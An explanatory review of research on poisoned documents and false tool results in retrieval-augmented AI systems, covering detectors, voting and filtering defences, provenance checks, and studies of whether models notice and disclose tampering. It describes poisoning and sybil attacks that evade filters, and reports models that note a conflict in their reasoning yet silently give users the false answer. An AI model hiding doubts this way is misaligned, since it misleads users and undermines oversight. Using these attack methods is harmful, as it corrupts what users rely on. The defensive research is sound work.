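More careful reading can't expose the false sentence about a check on the pump, or a pressure limit changed from 6 to 8 bar everywhere it appears. By Bayes' rule, text that is equally likely to appear in a genuine or a tampered document doesn't change the probability of tampering.

### What no reader can detect

A reader starts with some idea of how common tampering is and revises it after reading the text:

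odds of tampering after reading = odds before reading × *P*(text | altered) / *P*(text | genuine).

Both probabilities depend on what the reader knows about pumps, the plant and the way people alter documents. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, an altered report is as likely to contain this text as a genuine one, and reading the text does not change the odds that the report was altered.

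Suppose the reader knows that half of all pumps of this kind have a limit of 6 bar and half have a limit of 8, and that a saboteur would swap one figure for the other. Half of the genuine reports and half of the altered ones would then give 8 bar, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If one report in 1,000 has been altered, the chance that this one is altered is still one in 1,000 after the reader has read it. Any detector, however capable its model, would flag the same share of altered reports as of genuine ones, which means an AUROC of 0.5.

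Knowing more about these pumps changes the ratio. If nine in ten have a limit of 6 bar, then 10% of genuine reports and 90% of altered ones give 8 bar. The ratio is 9, and the chance of tampering rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is still too low to act on. The data sheet for this particular pump would help more. Suppose it gives 6 bar, and that genuine reports disagree with their data sheets once in 100 times because of typing errors, while altered ones always do. The ratio is then 100, and the chance of tampering is about 9%. Most disagreements would be typing errors, but the plant would want to correct those too.

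### The Tampere experiment

The detector that Giri and colleagues built at Tampere University in Finland ran into this limit. It scores each retrieved document on five signals:

1. phrases typical of tampering, such as orders to override earlier instructions
2. odd formatting, such as too many capital letters or suspicious repetition
3. contradiction between the first and second halves of the document
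4. contradiction between the document and the others retrieved with it
5. distance between the document's embedding and the average of the group

Only signals 4 and 5 use anything outside the document. The program combines all five into a probability of poisoning, *P*, and then calculates a trust score:

trust = 0.40*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*),

where *F* measures how strongly the documents support the model's answer and *C* how well the documents agree with one another. A score below 0.5 triggers a warning. Because *P* can lower the score by at most 0.25, a model that ignored an inserted order and answered from the rest of the text could pass in spite of an obvious attack. The program therefore cuts the score by up to 40% when *P* exceeds 0.70. For example, a score of 0.59 with a *P* of 0.9 falls to 0.43. This correction came into play for inserted instructions, where *P* averaged 0.99.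 For swapped names and numbers *P* stayed near 0.32, so the trust score hardly moved.

The documents were very short, each a question with its best answer in about 20 to 30 words. The researchers ran 50 questions on clean documents and the same 50 after altering 30% of the documents, so each run had about 15 altered items and 85 clean ones:

| Type of edit | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
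| Inserted instruction | 100% | 80–100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 30–75% |
| Subtle rewording | 20% | 7–45% |
| Swapped names and numbers | 0% | 0–20% |

The intervals are wide, and those for contradictions and subtle rewording overlap. The detector raised at most one false alarm in each of these runs. Its recall may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because altered documents that the search never retrieved also counted as missed.

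On a mixture of edits, *F* alone caught nothing, which is unsurprising, since a false document supports a false answer as well as a true document supports a true one. *F* also depends on how the answering model writes. When the researchers replaced Llama 3.3 70B with Qwen 3.5 35B, false alarms on the mixed edits rose from 0 to between 21 and 23 out of 85, because Qwen hedged its answers and the documents seemed to support them less. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the detector was right 73% of the time, while a program that called everything clean would have been right 85% of the time.

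Giri and colleagues call the missed swaps an architectural limit because neither changing the threshold nor retrieving more documents caught them. That is true of their detector, which consists of hand-written rules, a small model for judging contradictions and a small embedding model. The same limit doesn't necessarily apply to a frontier model, which could catch some of the swaps from memory if it knew the public facts in the documents.

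### Answering from each passage separately

Suppose the plant's collection also holds the manufacturer's data sheet and an inspection log, and both give 6 bar. A model that reads all three documents together might give either figure. If it answers from each document separately, the altered report can affect only one of the three answers.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, which is based on this idea. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group, and combines the answers. This is harder than counting votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes its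 final answer from those keywords without rereading the passages.

Limiting each answer's influence in this way lets the researchers prove that some answers will stay correct whatever an attacker writes. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, and the researchers could prove this for 38% of the questions. The guarantee covers only a small number of malicious passages, and most of the tests assumed one malicious passage in ten. Against two known attacks, RobustRAG cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Voting helped less against the attack in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), whose success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten.

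In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) look for agreement among the answers without counting keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. The program drops passages from which the model can't answer.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradiction.
3. The program finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
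4. The model answers again from the passages in that set.

In one example, passages 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another, and so do passages 1, 2 and 5. The program keeps 1, 2 and 3 because the search engine ranked passage 3 above passage 5.

The main tests used inserted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages per question, one malicious passage at the top of the list cut accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 66.6% to 31.2%. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy was 66.0% without an attack and 59.6% with one. When the malicious passage was last in the list, accuracy was 65.4%. There is also a proof that the method will very probably exclude every malicious passage if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, the contradiction checker rarely errs and the list is long enough.

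Researchers disagree about whether to trust the ranking of search results. Shen and colleagues rely on it because search companies have spent two decades making their top results hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate rankings and timestamps. Shen and colleagues have a good case for web search, but a company's internal search usually ranks documents by how closely they match the question. If someone alters a pump's maintenance report, the report still matches a question about the pump as well as it did before, so it could easily come first.

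Answering from each document separately doesn't work well when the facts are spread over several documents. If the maintenance report identifies the pump only by part number and the data sheet lists limits by part number, neither document alone is enough to answer the question. Voting can also correct the answer without revealing the tampering. The user gets the right figure, 6 bar, but nobody learns that one report gives 8 bar unless the program also shows the separate answers.

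### Filtering the retrieved passages

RAGuard, a system by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), tests how much the answer depends on each passage. The model first answers from all the passages, then answers again with each one left out in turn. The score for passage *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (1 − *sᵢ*) + 0.5 · max(0, Δ*Hᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*Hᵢ* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The program removes the passage with the highest score, and the model answers once more. A planted passage has to change the answer in order to succeed, and the score measures that change. RAGuard also trains the search system to rank planted passages lower.

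In one test, Kumar and colleagues altered documents for 10% of the Natural Questions items. Attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time against an ordinary search system and 7.2% of the time against the specially trained one. None succeeded when the leave-one-out filter was used. This is limited evidence for the filter, because each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, which left between 3 and 19 successful attacks to prevent. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

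A passage can strongly affect the answer either because it is false or because it is the only one with the relevant fact. If the maintenance report is the only retrieved document that gives the pressure limit, leaving it out changes the answer more than leaving out any other document, so RAGuard could remove it even if nobody had altered it. Small changes may instead go undetected. Kumar and colleagues warn that true and false answers that differ only by a year in a date may be too similar to produce a high score. An answer of 8 bar is probably just as hard to distinguish from one of 6 bar.

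RAGuard can also fail if two planted passages agree. Leaving out either one changes little, because the other still supports the false answer. The researchers propose removing passages over several rounds, but haven't reported results for this. With five passages, one round already requires generating six answers before the final one.

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, put three filters between the search and the model:

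- **Clustering.** A second embedding model sorts the passages into three groups, and the program keeps the largest.
- **Structure.** The program drops a passage if its opening words repeat the question, since attackers often copy the question to make the search retrieve their text.
- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, then judges whether each passage contradicts that answer. The program drops passages that clearly do.

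The default version runs the consistency filter only when the other two disagree. The researchers planted five false passages for each of 100 questions from three collections. The attack's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several documents), and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO (a collection of web searches). TRIS answered 58% of the HotpotQA questions correctly under attack, compared with 74% for an undefended system with no attack.

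Testing the filters separately on Natural Questions shows where the protection comes from. These are the attack's success rates when the planted passages repeated the question, and when a program had optimised their openings for the search system:

| Filters in use | Repeated question | Optimised opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Structure | 4% | about 71% |
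| Consistency | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and structure | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Almost all of the protection against the simpler attack comes from noticing the repeated question, which doesn't show whether the passage is true. An attacker can avoid detection by rephrasing the question. With rephrased openings on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 32% of the time when the defense used clustering and structure, and 15% when the consistency filter checked every passage. That check added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

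The consistency filter compares passages with the model's memory, so it doesn't work on subjects the model has no memory of. Munir and colleagues tried it on ten questions about events after the model's training cutoff. It returned no verdict on any of them and didn't wrongly remove any passages, while the other two filters still removed all 30 planted passages. None of the three filters would be likely to catch the altered pump report, because the report doesn't open with the user's question, its embedding is almost the same as before the edit, and the model has no memory of the pump.

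TRIS isn't clearly more accurate than voting. In a smaller test with 30 questions from each collection, a well-tuned RobustRAG, a voting method, limited the attack's success rate to 6.7% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA. But it called the model 31 to 36 times per question, while the default version of TRIS usually needs one call.

### Searching a whole collection

Voting and filtering work only on passages that a search has returned. If someone asks when technicians last inspected the pump, the search may not return the data sheet, in which case nothing will contradict the altered limit. Finding the contradiction requires searching for other documents that mention the limit.

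*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford that takes a single fact from Wikipedia and searches the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. CLAIRE is an agent, so it can use what it finds in one search to guide the next. It can also look up which of two similarly named people or places a passage means, and ask a language model to explain a technical term. After up to ten steps, it gives the fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 and shows the evidence to a human reviewer.

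An ordinary fact-checking program can stop when it finds one source that supports a claim, but CLAIRE has to keep looking for sources that contradict it. For example, Wikipedia's article on François de Bourbon-Montpensier says he was born in 1492 and received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A program that stopped at the first article would have marked the 1515 date as supported.

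To test CLAIRE, the researchers collected 955 facts from important Wikipedia articles. Of these facts, 34.7% contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. With GPT-4o, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1% on the half of the facts used for testing. A simpler system that searched once and had the model judge all the results together reached 73.0%, so CLAIRE's extra steps added little. The test was harder than checking random facts, because the researchers had first discarded most of the facts for which a quick search found no conflict. The test may favour CLAIRE slightly, because the people who labelled the facts saw CLAIRE's findings. A current model might do considerably better than GPT-4o.

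CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour using CLAIRE to look for inconsistencies in one article, and half an hour using any other tools they liked on another. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The group was small. The articles also all contained several known inconsistencies, so an editor would find fewer in a randomly chosen article.

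The researchers also ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them. From this they estimate that at least 3.3% (±1.7 percentage points) of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in it. Over half of the inconsistencies in their collection were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

These are ordinary mistakes, as far as anyone knows, so a contradiction is a weak sign of tampering. Suppose somebody altered one Wikipedia fact in 1,000, and CLAIRE found every contradiction without a false alarm. At the estimated rate, it would find about 33 contradictions caused by honest mistakes for each altered fact. A contradiction also doesn't show which source is wrong. If the plant's report gives 8 bar and its inspection log gives 6, somebody still has to check the pump or ask the manufacturer.

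CLAIRE raised many false alarms because it lacked context. It confused people and places with the same name, treated rounded figures as contradictions, and compared facts from different periods. A plant's records would cause similar false alarms. Two pumps may share a name, and a limit of 8 bar may be correct for a pump that the plant replaced last year.

### When agreement misleads

If four documents give 8 bar and one gives 6, a majority vote favours 8, even though three of the four may have copied the figure from the fourth, an altered report. Textual critics faced the same problem with manuscripts, so they count nine copies of one lost original as a single source.

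Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no program can solve this problem from the documents' contents alone. Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time. Both answer yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance that yes is correct is 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

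A program that has only the two reports can't distinguish between the cases, so any probability it gives will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

Reading the same source again helps only up to a point. If the source's own error has variance σ² and each reading adds an independent error with variance ν², the average of *m* readings has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/*m*.

Taking more readings of a source reduces random error but not the error that all the readings share. If someone has altered a report, the alteration is a shared error, so a thousand summaries of that report would still converge on the wrong value.

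Bara tested this by having a small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimate each company's revenue. He combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate from one memo, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, the range was far too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, treating them as independent caused no problem.

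Bara used a program to group estimates by how similarly their explanations were worded, but this didn't reveal which estimates shared a source. Changing how the texts presented the information changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04.

An attacker can exploit this by planting several differently worded versions of one falsehood. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ten passages per question, six of them from one attacker. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the six were near-identical and 22.8% when their wording varied. It gave the correct answer only 16.4% and 19.2% of the time, respectively. With near-identical passages, it mostly declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. The guarantees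 of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG also don't apply when an attacker controls six of ten passages.

Lee and Kim found that a filter for repeated wording caught all the near-identical groups and none of the varied ones. A filter based on similarity of meaning caught 85.8% of the varied groups at a setting that wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest passages on the same topic. Honest sources on the same subject also resemble each other, so a stricter filter removes more passages that really do corroborate one another.

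Weighting sources by reputation only partly protects against tampering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. The models generally preferred claims from government bodies and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

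A model can be misled without a majority of false passages, and true passages can also lead it to wrong answers. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory and supplied three passages for each. GPT-4o got 38% of them wrong when all three passages came from Wikipedia, 42% when one was false, 46% when two were false and 57% when all three were false. The first two increases are only about three questions each. The error rate with clean passages was probably high because those passages were relevant but incomplete. Without that baseline, readers would attribute too many of the errors to the false passages.

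A record of where each document got its information would let a program count sources instead of documents. Bara warns that such records can show that two reports share a source, but can't prove that two reports are independent. Two data sheets from different suppliers might both rely on the same faulty test without any record of it. People who want their claims to look independent may also hide or falsify where the claims came from.

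### Hashes, signatures and version histories

A hash of the original document can also show whether a copy has changed at all. A hash function turns a file into a short, fixed-length string, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, a common choice. Changing a 6 to an 8 in the file produces a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. Lee and Kim publish SHA-256 hashes of their test data so that other researchers can check that they have the same questions and passages.

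A plant could compute and store the hash of each maintenance report on the day the technician files it. If somebody later changed the pressure limit or deleted a sentence, the new hash wouldn't match the stored one. But this works only if the person who edits the report can't also replace the stored hash.

Digital signatures reduce that risk. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature from the document's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An editor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered report. He could still remove the signature, so the plant would have to reject unsigned reports. An editor who steals the key can sign any report.

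A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, that the signer wrote it, or that nobody altered it before the signing. If the technician typed 8 instead of 6 and then signed the report, the signature would still be valid. If a papal clerk had signed the Donation of Constantine, a forgery, in the eighth century, his signature would have proved only that the wording hadn't changed since he signed it.

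Signature checks can also fail when nobody has tampered with the document. Saving a file in another format changes its hash even if every word stays the same. Retrieval systems extract the text from a file and cut it into passages, so the signature on the original file doesn't match the passage that reaches the model. The software would need to check the signature before extracting the text, then store a hash of each passage and check it just before the model receives the passage. This would catch an edit in the document store or a cache, but not a false document that somebody added to the collection.

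A version history keeps the earlier texts, so it can show where the report changed as well as whether it did. For example, it could show that a particular account changed the pressure limit from 6 bar to 8 on a particular day. To make the history hard to rewrite, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

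The history still can't show whether the change was wrong. An engineer may have raised the limit after the plant fitted stronger seals, or corrected a typing error from 2019. The history also starts only when the document enters the system. If someone altered the report before uploading it, the first version already gives 8 bar.

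## What models notice and what they tell the user

If somebody changes the pressure limit in a document, a version history can show the change, but only to a person who opens it. Someone who asks a model for the limit will usually learn of the problem only if the model mentions it. The model may not mention it because it noticed nothing, or because it noticed something suspicious and left that out of its answer. The user gets a confident "8 bar" either way, but the model needs to read more critically in the first case and only needs to report what it noticed in the second.

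### False results from three tools

An early study of silent errors, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave models a broken calculator that returned wrong numbers without an error message. Yang and colleagues, at Seoul National University, tested 14 models with three tools. For each tool they took a correct result and altered only the part that the answer depended on:

- **Web search.** A language model rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text. Results about Germany's chancellor, for example, named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.
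- **Summaries.** A second model returned five-sentence summaries of papers and novels, with one main claim replaced by a false one. One summary described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- **Code.** A program multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the 300 arithmetic problems it also reversed the sign.

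The main measure is

adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the false content / runs in which the agent received it.

The override rate is the same fraction, counting only items that the model answers correctly without the tool. For search and code, that meant at least two of three attempts. An agent that looks up last week's news has little choice but to adopt what it finds, so a high adoption rate alone doesn't show that it trusts its tools too much. The override rate counts cases where the model had a correct answer available and gave the false one. These are the averages for the 14 models:

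| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Cruder errors were easier to resist, though sometimes only slightly. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time, perhaps because an invented name like "Teslan Fengrave" is at least the right kind of answer. In the arithmetic problems, agents adopted 56.3% of the false results that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. A model can notice a wrong sign without redoing the calculation, but it has no similarly easy way to notice that a pressure limit has been changed from 6 bar to 8.

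Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates were between 48.9% and 59.3%, and their override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%, so stronger models have the problem too. With so few questions, the rates are too imprecise to rank the four models. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 14% to 55%.

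These experiments involve tools, but most of the results seem to apply to ordinary documents too. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool result, as text from the user, and under the heading "Context". The models adopted false search results 75.4%, 77.4% and 82.7% of the time, respectively, and false summaries 39.0%, 36.7% and 37.4% of the time. Arithmetic was the only exception, with adoption at 40.2% from the tool but 1.8% from the user and 3.8% under the heading. When the number was in the prompt, the models had no code to run and probably did the calculation themselves.

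Another test resembles the case of one altered sentence in a longer text. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents with the help of an eight- to ten-sentence reading report. When somebody had changed the decisive sentence, the models gave the false answer 94.7% of the time. Without the report they answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly, so they had little other information to rely on. People who rely on a model's summary of a file similarly have little else to check it against.

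### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents rarely warned the user when they adopted a false result. Yang and colleagues examined 25,659 answers that adopted one and found warnings in 4.2%. The answers came from the search and code tests and included both plausible and crude errors. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, produced two thirds of the warnings. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

Some of these agents had expressed doubts before they answered. The table shows how often the final reasoning of four models mentioned a conflict, and how often it mentioned the correct value, in runs where the agent then adopted a plausible false result:

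| Model | Conflict, search | Conflict, code | Correct value, search | Correct value, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 49.9% | 87.9% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.3% | 96.0% | 28.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.4% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 0.8% |

The two Qwen models warned the user in 13 of these 1,929 answers. The table may undercount doubts in the GPT models' reasoning, because OpenAI provides only summaries of it. But the "conflict" columns also count remarks about rounding and formatting, not just doubts about the value itself. The "correct value" columns are firmer evidence that an agent could have answered correctly.

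An agent that gets 41.2 by its own reasoning and 57.7 from the code executor may reasonably report 57.7, since it was prompted to use the executor and computers make fewer arithmetic errors than language models do. But it could also tell the user, in one sentence, that the two results disagree.

In other runs, the model doesn't notice the problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) put nine kinds of fault into the tools of agents working on multi-step tasks. Between 6% and 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, usually because the agent accepted bad data on first contact. Those agents detected nothing wrong, so a reminder to report doubts wouldn't have helped them.

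In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap with documents. They chose 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that all five of their models could answer reliably. For each question, they had a language model write a document supporting a wrong answer. The five models then read an encyclopedia-style version of the document, wrote a short justification and chose an answer. The researchers ran the same test on two older collections of false documents.

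About a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the justification for the user, while Claude did the reverse. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. When models failed, they usually followed the document without mentioning any problem. Less often, they pointed out the conflict and followed the document anyway. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest objections, which suggests that models are less likely to resist or report a falsehood when it is plausible.

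The two figures, a third and 4.2%, measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted warnings only in answers that had already adopted the false content, so they left out agents that noticed the problem and rejected it. Luo and colleagues' prompt also asked for a justification, which is a natural place to mention a conflict. Every document in their main test contradicted information the models had shown they already had. A model has no such information about one plant's pump, so it would probably object much less often to a changed pressure limit.

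A model that can describe a conflict when asked may not mention it while doing another task. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of replies. When they performed an ordinary task under the same instructions, 50% of replies didn't mention any tension, and only 7% stated that the personas were incompatible. The direct question may have prompted the models to look for a conflict, so the difference doesn't prove that they had noticed one during the task. It does suggest that a user who suspects a problem should ask the model about it.

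Agents that act instead of answering may have nowhere to put a warning. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks whose instructions conflicted with a stored user preference, such as a preference for plain wording when the task required a rigid data format. Agents resolved the conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and in 98.8% of those they wrote no text. The stakes were low, so the silence did little harm. But an agent that sets a controller to 8 bar after reading the altered pump report might also output only the tool call. A developer could add a required field to the tool where the agent states any doubts, or make the agent write to the user before it changes a setting.

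### What the probes detect

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of detection inside three open models. They trained linear probes on each model's internal activity just after the model received the first result from the code executor. The probes separated runs in which the agent accepted a correct result from runs in which it adopted a false one, with AUROCs of 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000.

A probe can use any difference between the two groups of numbers, so its success doesn't show that the models knew which numbers were false and passed them on anyway. The false numbers differed from the others in several ways besides being false. Modulo, logarithm and exponentiation problems had only positive answers, so a minus sign showed that a result was false. If an agent's code had rounded a result to three decimals, multiplying it by an arbitrary factor could also have left extra digits.

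The correct results and the adopted false results also came from different mixtures of problems. Under plausible corruption, Gemma 4 31B never adopted a false addition or modulo result, but it adopted 42% of the false logarithms. A probe could raise its score by recognising additions, which were common among the correct results and rare among the adopted false ones. This can't explain a perfect AUROC, since logarithms occurred in both groups, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The researchers kept all versions of a problem together when they divided the data for training and testing, which stops a probe from memorising individual problems but doesn't remove the other cues. A harder test would use false results that are correct answers to other problems of the same type, with the same sign and number of digits.

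Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for more of these cues. They gave small open models two versions of each multi-step arithmetic problem, one with a wrong result from an earlier step. Their probes separated the versions with AUROCs above 0.98. The researchers acknowledge that digits, units and size could help a probe tell the versions apart, so they trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth. The probes still detected the errors, so they had learned more than the marks of one type of error.

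Even so, most of the signal appeared in the first layer. Before that layer, a probe on the last word had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, because that word was the same in both versions. After it, the AUROC was about 0.9. A single layer can carry information from earlier words to the last one, but it probably can't check a chain of arithmetic, so simpler features may account for much of the score.

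The probes were also nearly useless for predicting whether an error would lead to a wrong final answer. One explanation is that the models didn't use the information the probes detected. Another is that the probes scored nearly every corrupted problem close to the maximum, so the scores varied too little to predict anything. Neither explanation supports the idea that the models had concluded there was an error and withheld that conclusion.

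Probes for dishonesty have similar weaknesses. In one control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model's response stated no value, so there was nothing to lie about, but the probes still separated the different instructions. In the stress tests in *Position* (2026), deception probes often fired on harmless sarcasm and recitation. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. Kale and Vishwanath found that probes for inserted instructions had much the same problem, because the probes had learned the length and timing of tool outputs.

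*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) makes the strongest claim for hidden knowledge. It compares cases where a model corrected a false statement with cases where a routine request led it to continue without correcting it. The model's surprise at the false words and its internal activity were nearly the same in both, so the paper concludes that the model registers the error but doesn't act on it. But we would expect similar activity whenever a model reads the same words twice. Evidence that the model recognised the falsehood would have to show that it responds differently to a true version of the sentence.

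Changing the internal activity is a more direct test than reading it. Yang and colleagues took the average difference between activity after false results and activity after correct ones, then added some of that difference while the agents worked on 100 new problems with false results. If the difference represented a usable doubt, adding more of it should have produced more correct answers. A small amount raised Qwen3-30B's correct answers from 23% to 29% but lowered Gemma's from 17% to 7%. Subtracting it raised Gemma's score to as much as 36%. A large amount also cut Qwen's score on problems with correct results from 100% to 10%. For now, an agent's written doubts are better evidence than a probe's score that the agent noticed something.

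### A swapped word and an edited train of thought

Two studies altered text that models had produced themselves, so the researchers had full control over what changed and when. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model continued. Each model answered 100 questions with 101 different replacements.

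Surprisal rose in all 19 models. Cetoli measured it over the eight tokens after each swap, excluding the swapped word, and compared it with the average for an untouched answer. It rose by 0.06 to 0.54, which means the typical probability of a model's next word fell by 6% to 42%. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the measure shows how unsure they were about continuing. Any program that predicts words would be less sure after an unexpected "scarf" in the middle of a sentence, so the rise shows that the swap affected the models' predictions but doesn't show that they identified the swap.

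Three of the 19 tested models classified the replies by majority vote, and a reply could fall into more than one group. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, 1% to 46% remarked that a word was out of place, and 12% to 48% still gave the right answer. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been replaced. The models with the largest rise in surprisal were not the ones that commented most. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise, 0.54, and remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% with a rise of 0.18.

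Models that did comment usually invented an innocent cause. When asked how many letters the English alphabet has, one model blamed the word "doormat" on a mistake in the user's question. Another apologised for writing "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say. These explanations were false, but nobody had told the models that a program might interfere with their words, and a typing error is normally a much more likely explanation than sabotage.

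*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* used more realistic edits. The researchers took the written reasoning of four open models, altered half of the examples, and asked the models whether each one had changed. Some edits inserted an irrelevant step, some deleted the second half, and some substituted another model's reasoning. In early trials without a warning, the models did no better than chance. When warned that somebody might have modified the reasoning, they did modestly better than chance, though often not by a statistically clear margin. They frequently failed to notice even that half the reasoning was missing.

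To test localisation, the researchers altered every example, told the models what kind of edit to look for, and asked which step it affected. The models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. Missing a paraphrase does little harm because the meaning stays the same, but a deletion can remove something important. Relevant insertions were much harder to detect. In a related test, accuracy dropped well below chance when the inserted step concerned the problem but didn't follow from the step before it. A forger would normally write this kind of insertion rather than an irrelevant one.

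The results on edited reasoning probably carry over in part to documents. The models did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own, so they seem to have relied on a general ability to spot oddities, which they could also use on a document. But reasoning often has false starts and abrupt turns, so a missing step may be harder to notice there than in a finished document. The study also didn't include any of the leading closed models, because their providers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning.

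The rates in *Sleight of Word* apply less well to tampered documents. A saboteur is unlikely to replace "the" with "scarf" throughout a maintenance report, and a model reading a damaged sentence doesn't have to continue writing it. The paper's test for whether a model recognizes a substitution is also stricter than most users need. Someone asking about the pump would be helped by learning that the report gives two different limits, even if the model assumed a typing error. The share of replies that mentioned the odd word is therefore more relevant, and it varied greatly between models.

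### Instructions, labels and further training

A warning or an instruction is the cheapest remedy to try. Alharbi's models, for example, found nearly twice as many planted errors when he told them what to check. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of their models. The first told the agent to compare a result with what it already knew, the second to verify a conflicting result with another tool call, and the third to disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows accuracy when the tool was right and adoption when it was plausibly wrong:

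| Instruction | Accuracy, search | Accuracy, summaries | Accuracy, code | Adoption, search | Adoption, summaries | Adoption, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 68.1% | 99.8% | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 63.7% | 100.0% | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 69.9% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 66.4% | 99.9% | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

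The instruction to compare reduced adoption of tampered information most for search and summaries, but it also made agents reject correct information. Nearly all of the lost accuracy in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, so developers would have to test the instruction on their own model. Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to verify, which barely reduced accuracy.

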